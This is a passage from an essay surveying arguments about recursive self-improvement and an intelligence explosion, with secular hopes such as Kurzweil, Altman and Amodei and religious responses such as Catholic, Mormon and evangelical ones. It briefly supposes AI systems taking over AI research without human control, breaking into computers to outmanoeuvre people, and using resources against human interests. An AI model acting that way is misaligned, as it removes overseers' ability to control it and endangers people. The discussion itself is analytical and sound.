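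It also can't show that intelligence grows quickly. Ord thinks that general measures of AI have the same problem, so defenders of the explosion can't prove their case by finding a scale on which progress accelerates. They need to know how much extra research each improvement makes possible, which neither the rating nor the odds measures.

El Louadi (2025) makes a similar mistake in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He notes that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the maximum score is 100, so the gains had to shrink as models approached it, however much the models were improving.

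### One example from the beginning of computing

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can agree that the thesis held then, but denies that it will keep holding through a long series of self-improvements.

Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. He says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers can avoid this objection by talking only about design ability, but then the example fails because it isn't obvious that Turing's computers could design anything, and because Turing's achievements suggest that his design ability was far above average rather than slightly above it.

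These criticisms of the example succeed, but the thesis could survive them. Its defenders can now point to several generations of AI models, each of which has done more of the work on the next. How much that helps depends again on how much growth is needed. At 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and a few years of evidence cannot show that progress would last that long. The evidence gives more support to a threefold increase, which takes only about 12.

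Thorstad also finds a historical mistake in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's example depends on falling recalcitrance, which he supported with Moore's law by assuming that roughly constant effort had kept computers improving. In fact, the effort had risen enormously, so recalcitrance in chip design was increasing.

### What events have overtaken

Some assumptions in Thorstad's May 2024 paper have held up poorly. He suggested that algorithms and neural network designs might already be close to the best achievable performance, but they evidently had plenty of room to improve. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

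He also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which AI's performance grew exponentially. METR offered one in 2025. Its "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord describes its growth as exponential or perhaps faster, but warns that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test.

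The end of Moore's law has mattered less than Thorstad expected because companies have bought far more chips. That fits his view that progress keeps getting more expensive, but the rising cost has not slowed AI down.

In November 2025 El Louadi wrote that there were no instances of the process Good described and no sign of acceleration. The second claim is now out of date, but the first remains true if it means a system that keeps improving itself without people. Thorstad's central point also stands, since a year or two of fast growth does not show that it will continue. He told Haimes that there are counter-models to his position, but that he has more often met people who deny having made the strong claim or who have moved on to other arguments for worrying about AI.

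### Whether an explosion is close

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used the laboratories' own figures to argue for doubt about an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he says the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he thinks each round would bring diminishing returns and that a runaway would take a major conceptual breakthrough.

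Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. They reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. Judging by benchmarks, a leading model should reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam admits that the benchmark tasks differ from OpenAI's, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to explain. He adds that, by Anthropic's figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

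This is good evidence that people were still essential in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about speed, because a researcher who has to step in every 15 minutes may still get far more done than before. Two months before METR's report appeared, Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. He had warned that forecasters keep underestimating AI and that he might be the next to do so.

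Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who recently joined OpenAI and was giving his own views, accepts METR's finding but thinks many people have misread it. He distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Even humans haven't done it, since parents don't design their children's brains.

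Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion by who is in charge, whereas Zhang and colleagues used "weak" and "strong" self-improvement to describe whether a system gets better at improving. Ball points out that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specified them, following goals set by human managers. He therefore sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion and almost none for strong recursion.

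He still sees some danger. Weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year than ever before, which could make it more dangerous in fields such as chemistry and code-breaking. He supports outside evaluators working within the companies, public incident reports and laws to keep people in control. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies also rely on AI to monitor their systems and study how to make them safe. However, people may not notice when weak recursion becomes strong, because a company can let its AI specify a few more of the tasks each month without ever deciding to hand over the whole job.

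### Whether the explosion is the right thing to argue about

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, has no firm opinion about whether an explosion will come, but he thinks the question gets too much attention. If there is some level of ability at which AI takes off, slowing progress by half would delay it by only a few years, perhaps from 2028 to 2030. Preventing it would mean stopping AI completely, which he considers impossible. And if an explosion did come, AI safety research would immediately fall behind.

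He also doubts that an explosion would look very different from what is already happening. He points out that people don't call AI's sudden rise in mathematics an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects AI to seem godlike within the lifetimes of people alive today.

Smith's argument is hardly reassuring, because he would replace the fear of a sudden explosion with concern about rapid progress of any kind. His case against slowing down also assumes that a few years would achieve little. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 commentary, takes the opposite view. It puts a substantial chance on superintelligence in 2027 and says that no existing plan would make its arrival likely to go well. If so, two more years could be very valuable. Governments could also restrict the feedback loop itself, for example by requiring people to keep control of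 the research, instead of slowing all progress equally.

Yet AI has so far changed daily life less than many people expected. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, published in July 2026, Smith observed that AI had disrupted mathematics before trucking. A model had just disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, while long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had ten years earlier. Some people blame regulation and other obstacles for the limited change, while others suspect that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns.

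The most developed explanation is "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects arrive in stages, not that they are minor, and they compare AI to the industrial revolution. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users experiment, and finally whole organisations change how they work, which takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that they should rearrange the factory around the assembly line.

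Their position on self-improvement has become more cautious. In 2025 O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quoted Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to these patterns. In his July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. This concession is useful because it makes clear what would count against the theory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, had described the framework as a worldview opposed to the one that expects superintelligence, and warned readers not to adopt it just because a new model had disappointed them.

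Narayanan still isn't very worried about recursive self-improvement. He treats it, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which guarantees any of the others. A laboratory might announce that an AI had built its successor when the AI had only tried thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked. Such a search could make models faster and cheaper, because a computer can check speed and cost. It might not improve creativity much, because nobody knows how to test creativity properly.

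Narayanan also thinks many of the limits on superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment may need trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. No intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors grow too quickly, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits. In most other tasks, he says, people are held back by their knowledge and tools rather than their biology, so better AI makes them more capable too.

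These are strong reasons to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would put everyone out of work or cure cancer within months, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could do harm. An AI system that breaks into computers does not have to wait for clinical trials or for offices to reorganise. It also may not need to predict the weather, only to be better than the people trying to stop it. Narayanan answers that people should never give AI that much power. He thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a disaster, even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He admits that preventing it will take hard work in policy and politics.

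## Those who welcome superhuman AI: secular and religious hope

Narayanan wants to limit AI's power, but others look forward to the changes that far more powerful AI could bring. The secular ones mostly point to a trend in technology, and the religious ones to what they believe God intends, though a few rely on both.

### Kurzweil's curve

The most important trend for Kurzweil is the falling price of computing, which he treats as one case of a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, and fire and the wheel took people tens of thousands of years, but the World Wide Web took only a few years. In a second feedback loop, people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up its progress further. Any one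 method of computing eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expected another to take over. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that integrated circuits were the fifth method in a row to keep the price of computing falling.

Kurzweil also claimed that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Unlike computing speed per dollar, overall progress has no unit of measurement. Kurzweil counted "paradigm shifts", so his estimate depends on which inventions count as one.

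The main objection on the secular side is economic. A trend like this depends on spending, and the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research shows how fast costs can rise. Kurzweil's second feedback loop is a partial answer, because better computers attract more investment, but investment can't outgrow the economy forever.

Kurzweil wrote that progress would get out of people's control and that they would lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug". He found this hopeful because he expected people to merge with the machines, so the new intelligence would still be human civilization. People who chose not to merge would have the machines as their "transcendent servants", and looking after these people would take only a trivial part of the machines' thinking. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that the machines would do this, since a system with other goals has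 a use for even a trivial share of its resources.

Kurzweil also hopes to live to see it. Time reports his view that medical progress now gives people back about four months of life for every year they age. Once it gives back more than twelve, people would reach what he calls longevity escape velocity and could in principle live indefinitely. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he expects this between about 2029 and 2035. The yearly gain would have to triple within a decade or so, and researchers can learn how much a treatment lengthens lives only by waiting to see how long people live. Kurzweil takes about 80 pills a day to improve his chances, and in an interview quoted by PC Gamer, he says his fallback is to have his body frozen.

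### How his dates stand in 2026

Kurzweil told the podcast network TWiT that he counted 86 per cent of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 as correct to within a year. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half of them plainly wrong.

Kurzweil's best-known prediction has held up much better. Experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought human-level AI was a century away, while he predicted it for 2029. He has kept that date, and his standard is demanding because the AI must match an expert in every field at once. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as doubting that anything in 2026 will convince people. Patel now expects roughly the same achievement by 2030, so Kurzweil's date no longer looks eccentric.

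Even if the date proves right, that won't establish the law behind it. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he based the forecast on the price of computing, which has improved 75-quadrillionfold since 1939 and follows "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic graph. In 2001 he had said that the line curved upwards, because the doubling time had shrunk from three years to two and then to one. A straight line means a constant doubling time, which his newer figures put at about 18 months. The growth is still enormous, but its rate is no longer rising. At that pace, a thousand dollars will not buy the 10¹⁷ calculations per second that he projected for the early 2030s until about 2038. Recent progress in AI also owes a great deal to better training methods and to companies buying far more chips, neither of which his graph measures.

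Other predictions have fared worse. AI Scroll's *Ray Kurzweil's 'The Singularity Is Near'* notes that he expected fully self-driving cars to be widespread by the mid-2020s, and that their use is still limited. It also lists escape velocity among his unfulfilled predictions, but by his own dates that is not yet due. The lack of the nanobots he expects to patrol the bloodstream and connect brains to computers is more serious, because his version of the merger depends on something like them. If machines become superhuman on schedule but the connection to the brain is not ready, people will face a separate and superior intelligence, the situation that worries Christiano.

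### Altman and Amodei

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman offered a calmer version of the same hope. He described the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which other feedback loops would reinforce. Income from AI pays for more data centres, and once people have built the first million humanoid robots, those robots could mine the materials and run the factories to make more. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of electricity. Altman expected systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. Mathematical results in 2026 have confirmed the first prediction.

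He thinks the singularity is gentle because people get used to things. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to get rich so quickly that it can afford new policies to deal with this. The evidence that people adapt comes from earlier technologies, such as those of the industrial revolution, which could not improve themselves or resist being switched off.

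Altman sets two conditions, and his optimism depends largely on them. Developers must first solve the alignment problem, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it. Many people who fear an explosion would be content if developers met these conditions, but they object that nobody knows how. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a commentary on the essay, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a sympathetic newsletter that favours rapid growth, also warns that he is hardly a disinterested observer and asks whether his timeline is too optimistic.

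By July 2026 Altman was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that, a few days after the Hugging Face incident, he still expected it to be hugely positive. If a singularity can begin while daily life looks normal, almost any new AI ability can count as a sign of it, and it is hard to say what would show that he was wrong.

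In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. But he rejects the idea that such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world in days. He argues that more intelligence does little to help a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow, and that missing data, unpredictable systems, laws and physics also limit progress.

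Amodei, who used to be a biologist, thinks that intelligence would still help biology a great deal. Perhaps one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or measure cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei concludes that with enough talent, these discoveries could come ten times as often, so that a century of progress would take a decade.

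This is a better argument than one based on a curve, because biologists can check each step. It is stronger on discovery than on cures, since a drug that AI discovers in the fifth year may still need ten years of trials. Amodei hopes that AI will also help shorten the trials. The 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, so the prediction can't be proved wrong yet.

Amodei also says the good outcome is not assured. Quartz quotes his warning that it will take "a huge amount of effort and struggle". He published a sequel about the risks in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he worries governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate them, but remains optimistic. He dislikes hearing the heads of AI companies talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and thinks it is dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms.

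### The accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and see regulation mainly as an obstacle. Moynihan describes a version that borrows its vocabulary from thermodynamics. On this view, markets and technology are already building an inhuman superintelligence, and nature tends towards it. The most extreme supporters of this view would applaud humanity's replacement if humans stood in the way, though Moynihan suspects that some who say this mainly want attention. Even if nature did tend towards superintelligence, that would be no reason to help bring it about, since nature also tends towards the death of the sun.

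The more persuasive argument for speed is that delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. The investor Marc Andreessen made it in a 2023 manifesto, and it follows from what Kurzweil and Amodei hope for. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI is going to cure disease and ageing, a year's delay could lead to up to that many deaths. But with a little over eight billion people alive, a one per cent risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives. A year's delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would therefore save more lives than it lost, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. The argument for speed works only for someone who already thinks the risk is tiny or that a delay wouldn't reduce it.

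### Teilhard's Omega Point

Teilhard had a vision of the future much like the accelerationists' several decades before them. He was a stretcher-bearer in the First World War. According to Moynihan, he watched the moon rise over the trenches one night near the end of 1917 and thought the Earth would one day be as dead as the moon. He became convinced that mind would survive the death of planets, but only by leaving the human body.

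In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death in 1955, Teilhard argued that matter has grown steadily more complex and more conscious, from molecules to cells to human beings. He thought human minds were now drawing together across the planet and would eventually converge on what he called the Omega Point. He identified Omega with Christ, who he believed already exists and draws the world towards himself, so Omega is a cause of the process as well as its end.

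Teilhard's hope therefore rests on a trend in evolution and a doctrine about Christ, and few events could count against it. He regarded even the First World War as a growth spurt. Because his theory can count a world war as progress, it gives little guidance about whether a particular technology will turn out well. Catholic authorities objected to his theology. His superiors would not let him publish his main works, and in 1962 the Vatican warned that they contained serious doctrinal errors. Critics thought he had made salvation look like the natural result of evolution and left too little room for sin.

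The American physicist Frank Tipler turned the Omega Point into a physical theory in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He supposed that life would spread throughout the universe before the universe collapsed. The collapse would supply enough energy for infinite computation, and the intelligence controlling it, which Tipler equated with God, could bring back everyone who had ever lived by simulating them. Kurzweil tried something similar on a small scale when he built a program from his late father's writings. He found using it "a little bit like talking to him".

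Tipler's hope, unlike Teilhard's, can be tested, because it requires the universe to collapse. In 1998 astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Tipler replied that future life would reverse the expansion, which makes his theory depend on the beings whose existence it was meant to predict.

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, stays closer to Teilhard. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020) she treats AI as part of evolution's movement towards greater connection and consciousness. But she thinks AI needs religion to direct it towards love, and she has little sympathy for the transhumanist dream of enhancing separate individuals. Greater connection may not make people more loving, and twenty years of social media give some reason to fear that it won't.

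### Invention as a share in God's work

The Christian Transhumanist Association relies less on any theory of evolution. *The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation*, its five-point statement, begins with the belief that God is renewing creation, including humanity, and that Christ calls people to take part by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death. The statement also describes science and technology as expressions of an impulse to explore and discover that God gave humans when he made them in his image.

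The association's *Transformative Theology* finds this in the story of Noah, whom God told to build the largest piece of technology the ancient world could imagine to preserve life. It also criticises Christians who neglect the Earth because they expect God to rescue them from it. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Theology and Technology* traces this view of technology to the ninth-century philosopher Eriugena, who counted the mechanical arts among the gifts humans received with God's image.

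The affirmation says that technology, together with following Christ, "can empower" people to become what God made them to be. It does not mention AI, a singularity or any date. Neither a failed invention nor a dangerous one would refute this hope, because it rests on God's promise to renew the world. For the same reason, the affirmation gives no grounds for thinking that superhuman AI would be good, and a Christian who accepts all of it could still want to ban research on superhuman AI.

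The papacy rejects transhumanism, and some Protestants are just as critical. Winyard, in *Transhumanism*, argues that it would overturn the moral and physical limits God has set for his creatures, and that the affirmation gives up theological commitments for a vague wish to become more human. An evangelical writer quoted in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* objects that sin would remain however long people lived, and that even highly evolved people would still do horrible things. Christian transhumanists can accept this. Strom, in *A Christian Transhumanist Confession*, leaves the defeat of sin to Jesus and gives technology only a share in the renewal. But the critics' point applies fully to Kurzweil, who expects people to keep their own character through the merger and gain vastly more power to act on it.

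### The New God Argument

Mormons have long taught that human beings can become like God, so the idea of superhuman descendants is less foreign to them than to most Christians. Lincoln Cannon, a technologist and prominent Mormon transhumanist, has turned it into an argument that he and Joseph West first formulated in 2008. The latest version, in Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, runs as follows:

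1. Human civilization probably won't become extinct before it evolves into a superhuman one.
2. Either it probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization it probably will centralize power, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
3. As a superhuman civilization, it probably will decentralize power.
4. So superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
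5. Either human civilization probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization it probably won't create many worlds that emulate its own history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
6. As a superhuman civilization, it probably will create many such worlds.
7. So a superhuman civilization probably created our world.

According to the fifth step, if civilizations like ours go on to create many emulated worlds, those worlds will vastly outnumber the original ones, so ours is more likely to be emulated. Steps 4 and 7 together imply a compassionate creator, who Cannon thinks may qualify as God.

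Cannon claims that anyone who trusts in humanity's superhuman future should also trust in such a creator, though he does not claim to have proved that God exists. His argument begins with a decision to hope, which he calls the Courage Assumption, and he says the assumption may be false. The hope would fail if humanity went extinct or if a single power took control of everything. Altman's second condition guards against such a takeover.

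The philosopher Marek Wójtowicz (2025) examined an earlier version of the argument in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*. He found the logic sound as long as "probably" means a chance of more than half, which is not how everyone uses the word. He also thought the argument contradicted itself by having superhumanity both descend from humanity and create it. The new wording largely avoids this, because the civilization that created our world need not be the one we become.

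The new wording does not fix a problem in the final step. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a superhuman civilization created our world, and a 60 per cent chance that such a civilization is compassionate, the chance of a compassionate creator may be only 36 per cent. And if our world is a copy of someone's history, its creators chose to include the plagues and wars, which is evidence against their compassion.

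Wójtowicz mainly doubts that growing power would bring compassion. In *New God Argument (Version 3.3)*, Cannon (2016) reasoned that as more people gain the means of destruction, a civilization will stagnate or destroy itself unless it becomes more compassionate. That is a fair reason to expect powerful beings to cooperate with one another, but a weaker reason to expect them to be kind to humans, who could not threaten them. Many believers would also object that Cannon's creator is not God, because it evolved, another civilization may have created it, and it did not make everything that exists.

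### Who brings the future about

Cannon and Kurzweil expect much the same future, and even conservative Christians share some of their expectations. Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) predicted that Christ would soon lift believers into the sky. Both expected the universe itself to change within a generation, in stages that people could know in advance. Some scholars conclude that belief in the singularity is religious, but Cole-Turner also found a clear difference between the two views. Lindsey believed that God is there from the beginning and that human technology only makes matters worse, while Kurzweil expected technology to bring about the change and something godlike to appear at the end.

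Religious and secular optimists alike disagree among themselves about whether a good future is assured. Kurzweil thinks a law of technology assures it, Teilhard thinks Christ does, and the more extreme accelerationists think thermodynamics does. Amodei, Altman and Cannon think people could still ruin it. Only this second group has much reason to take precautions, and their hopes give them more to lose if things go wrong. Amodei says he concentrates on the risks because they are the only obstacle to a fundamentally good future.

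The two kinds of hope also differ in how far they depend on dates. Lindsey reasoned that the end would come within about 40 years of the founding of Israel in 1948. Cole-Turner observes that when such a date passes, believers usually revise the prediction and keep the wider faith. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 could also prove wrong, which is to his credit, because it means his forecast is definite enough to test. The Christian promise of a renewed creation has no date, so a believer can be certain of it and still have good reason to fear what AI may do in the next ten years.

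## Religious objections and religious alarm

Many believers fear what AI may do in the next ten years, but official religious statements are mostly about how people will use it. The most authoritative is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) by Pope Leo XIV. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later.

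By choosing this anniversary, Leo XIV linked AI to the industrial revolution's effects on workers. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII defended workers' right to a living wage and to form associations. He objected that a few very rich men had laid on the labouring poor a yoke little better than slavery, but he did not object to the technology itself. Two days after his own election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken the name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new threats to dignity, justice and work.

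In the encyclical, too, Leo mainly fears human power and a lowered idea of what a person is. He argues against transhumanism, asks for slower development and calls on people to disarm AI. He applies "disarm" to more than weapons. In his first week as pope, he told journalists that disarming words would help disarm the world.

A slower pace would also help with several of the dangers on Ord's list. The pope and Christiano can therefore favour similar policies for different reasons. They might disagree about what to slow down. Restricting only the use of AI to improve AI might satisfy someone who fears an explosion, but it would do little for someone worried about how employers, schools and armies use the systems they already have.

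### The person in Catholic teaching

Sixteen months before the encyclical, the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education published *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note on AI approved by Pope Francis. Journalists concentrated on its call for regulation, but, as Commonweal pointed out, much of it is about what human beings are. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the encyclical, finds that Leo built on the note's ethical groundwork mainly by widening the scope and giving the subject the full authority of the Church's social teaching.

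The note from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education is still the best source for the Catholic argument about intelligence. The dicasteries observe that some people expect AI to reach "superintelligence" and that others fear it could eclipse the human person. They think both groups wrongly assume that "intelligence" means the same thing in machines and in people. In AI research, the word describes how well a system performs tasks. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, and develops through experience, feeling and relationships.

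They also borrow Thomas Aquinas's distinction between reason, which works step by step, and intellect, which grasps a truth directly. They conclude that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that its abilities are only a fraction of what the human mind can do.

Whether they are right about machine minds matters less to the fear of an explosion than it may seem, because Chalmers's version of Good's argument depends only on what a machine does. The Catholic argument is that a superintelligence would not be superior to people in the way that matters most, which is compatible with the machine outmanoeuvring them. If anything, the argument adds a reason for alarm, because the two departments say that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment. A system that could run a laboratory but couldn't tell right from wrong would be more dangerous than one that could do both.

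Antiqua et Nova raises the possibility of human extinction in its discussion of weapons. It says that machines that can kill by themselves are only a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that researchers' concern about an "existential risk" demands serious attention. In June 2024, Francis had asked the G7 leaders to ban autonomous weapons and warned them that people would have no hope if they came to depend on the choices of machines. His warning is close to the secular fear of losing control, although Francis was thinking of people who hand their decisions over to machines, while Christiano was thinking of systems that take those decisions from people.

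The same idea of the person underlies the Church's opposition to transhumanism. The departments teach that body and soul form a single nature, so the body is part of the person. If so, a program that preserved someone's memories and habits would not preserve that person, and Kurzweil's merger with machines would be a loss even if it worked perfectly. In March 2026 the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, addressed transhumanism in *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026). *Vatican warns against “tech superhuman” myth* (Esparza, 2026) describes the document as a warning against the dream of a superhuman future, which cannot replace the Christian vision of human destiny.

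A secular reader who thinks the mind is a pattern that could run on other hardware has no reason to accept the Catholic position, but it has one practical advantage. Someone who values people for their abilities will find it hard to explain why people should still matter once machines do everything better. Catholics don't have this problem because they never based human worth on being more intelligent than everything else on Earth.

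### Idolatry

The older religious objection is that people will treat AI as a god. According to Mares (2026), the theologians on the commission warned that in a "world ruled by machines", people who put total trust in technology may exchange the living God for a "virtual God". The two departments had made the same point in *Antiqua et Nova*, which quotes the biblical Book of Wisdom on the man who makes idols: "he is better than the objects he worships since he has life" (reproduced in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3*, 2025).

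They add that AI may be a more seductive idol than a statue, because a statue has a mouth but cannot speak, while AI at least seems to speak. They think people who worship AI would really be worshipping humanity, since people built it and wrote nearly everything it learned from.

In his twelfth-century code of Jewish law, Maimonides wrote that idolatry began when people honoured the stars as God's servants, much as one honours a king's ministers. Later generations built temples to the stars, and eventually almost everyone forgot God. An engineer could follow the same path without first mistaking a machine for God, by trusting it because its advice is usually good, then because everyone else trusts it, and finally because nobody remembers how to decide without it. Conitzer's judge, who defers to an opaque program, is already partway down this path.

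The objection that people would be worshipping an idol applies more directly to hopes for a singularity than to fears of one. Catholics and Jews who hold the traditional view believe that no created being can be God, however powerful, which rules out the candidates Tipler and Cannon propose. But idolatry is a fault in the worshipper, so a person can commit it with a weak chatbot, and a superintelligence could kill everyone even if nobody worshipped it.

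### Evangelicals between confidence and alarm

American evangelicals took up AI early. In April 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission published a statement of principles with dozens of signatories. The signatories expected AI to surpass many human abilities but wrote that they did not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace human beings as his image. The commission's president, Russell Moore, was less calm. In remarks quoted by Christianity Today (2019), he said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI, and he urged the Church to be proactive in understanding them.

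The two attitudes are compatible. Someone can be sure that God will bring human history to a good end and still dread what happens before then, as Christians have dreaded plagues and wars. In a 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptists asked Christians to approach AI with hope in God's final purposes instead of embracing it uncritically or rejecting it out of fear. They also asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with the utmost care.

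*Christianity in the Age of AI*, an open letter to President Trump in May 2025, came closer to the secular alarm. In it, Johnnie Moore, Samuel Rodriguez and colleagues appealed for what they called wise leadership. Moore is a minister and publicist who had served on Trump's evangelical advisory board, and Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. In the letter's central sentence, quoted in TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, they ask for rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but not of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

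A secular researcher could have written that sentence, apart from its opening appeal to faith. The rest of the letter is more distinctive. In an excerpt quoted by Quintanilla, the signatories tell Trump that he is the "AI President" and that Divine Providence has made him the world's leader to guide the technology. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* describes the letter's tone as optimistic. The signatories' main practical request was modest. According to Fox News, they wanted a council that would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

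They also claimed that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which nobody needs to work. Genesis partly supports this claim. God puts Adam in the garden to tend it, so work comes before the first sin, but exhausting toil comes afterwards as a punishment. It would be hard to object on these grounds to a machine that ended only the toil.

The letter depends on a clear line between tools and autonomous machines, but developers keep moving systems across it. An AI that suggests experiments to a researcher is a tool, but it becomes an autonomous machine if the researcher lets it choose the experiments, run them and act on the results. Anyone involved may not have decided to build such a machine. A government that wanted to follow the letter's advice would have to define how much independence to allow.

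Other evangelical campaigns have had nothing to do with superhuman AI. In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a plan to stop American states from regulating AI. The National Association of Evangelicals supported the coalition because AI was already beginning to shape schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes. It added that even good uses have unintended consequences. Leaders who hold these views would want regulation even if AI never improved again.

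### Theologians on superintelligence

In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters argues that greater intelligence would not bring people closer to God, because intelligence has no built-in moral compass. Christians value love above intelligence, and being cleverer does not make a person or machine more loving. His view is close to the orthogonality thesis, the secular claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, but he bases it on a doctrine of sin. Clever people have always been able to do more harm than stupid ones, and he thinks transhumanists forget this when they expect progress to make everyone better.

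Peters also distinguishes a future that grows out of the present, as an oak grows from an acorn, from one that arrives from beyond it as a gift from God. He thinks transhumanists look to the first for a transformation that only the second can bring. On his view, even a successful intelligence explosion would not be salvation, but he gives no reason to think such an explosion won't happen.

Noreen Herzfeld, who has taught computer science and theology in Minnesota, starts from relationships. In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), she uses four conditions that the Swiss theologian Karl Barth set for a true encounter between people. Each person must look the other in the eye, speak and listen to the other, help the other, and do all of this gladly. Herzfeld argues that a machine without a body or feelings cannot fully meet these conditions. The last seems the hardest to meet, because a machine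 can help someone but can't be glad to do it.

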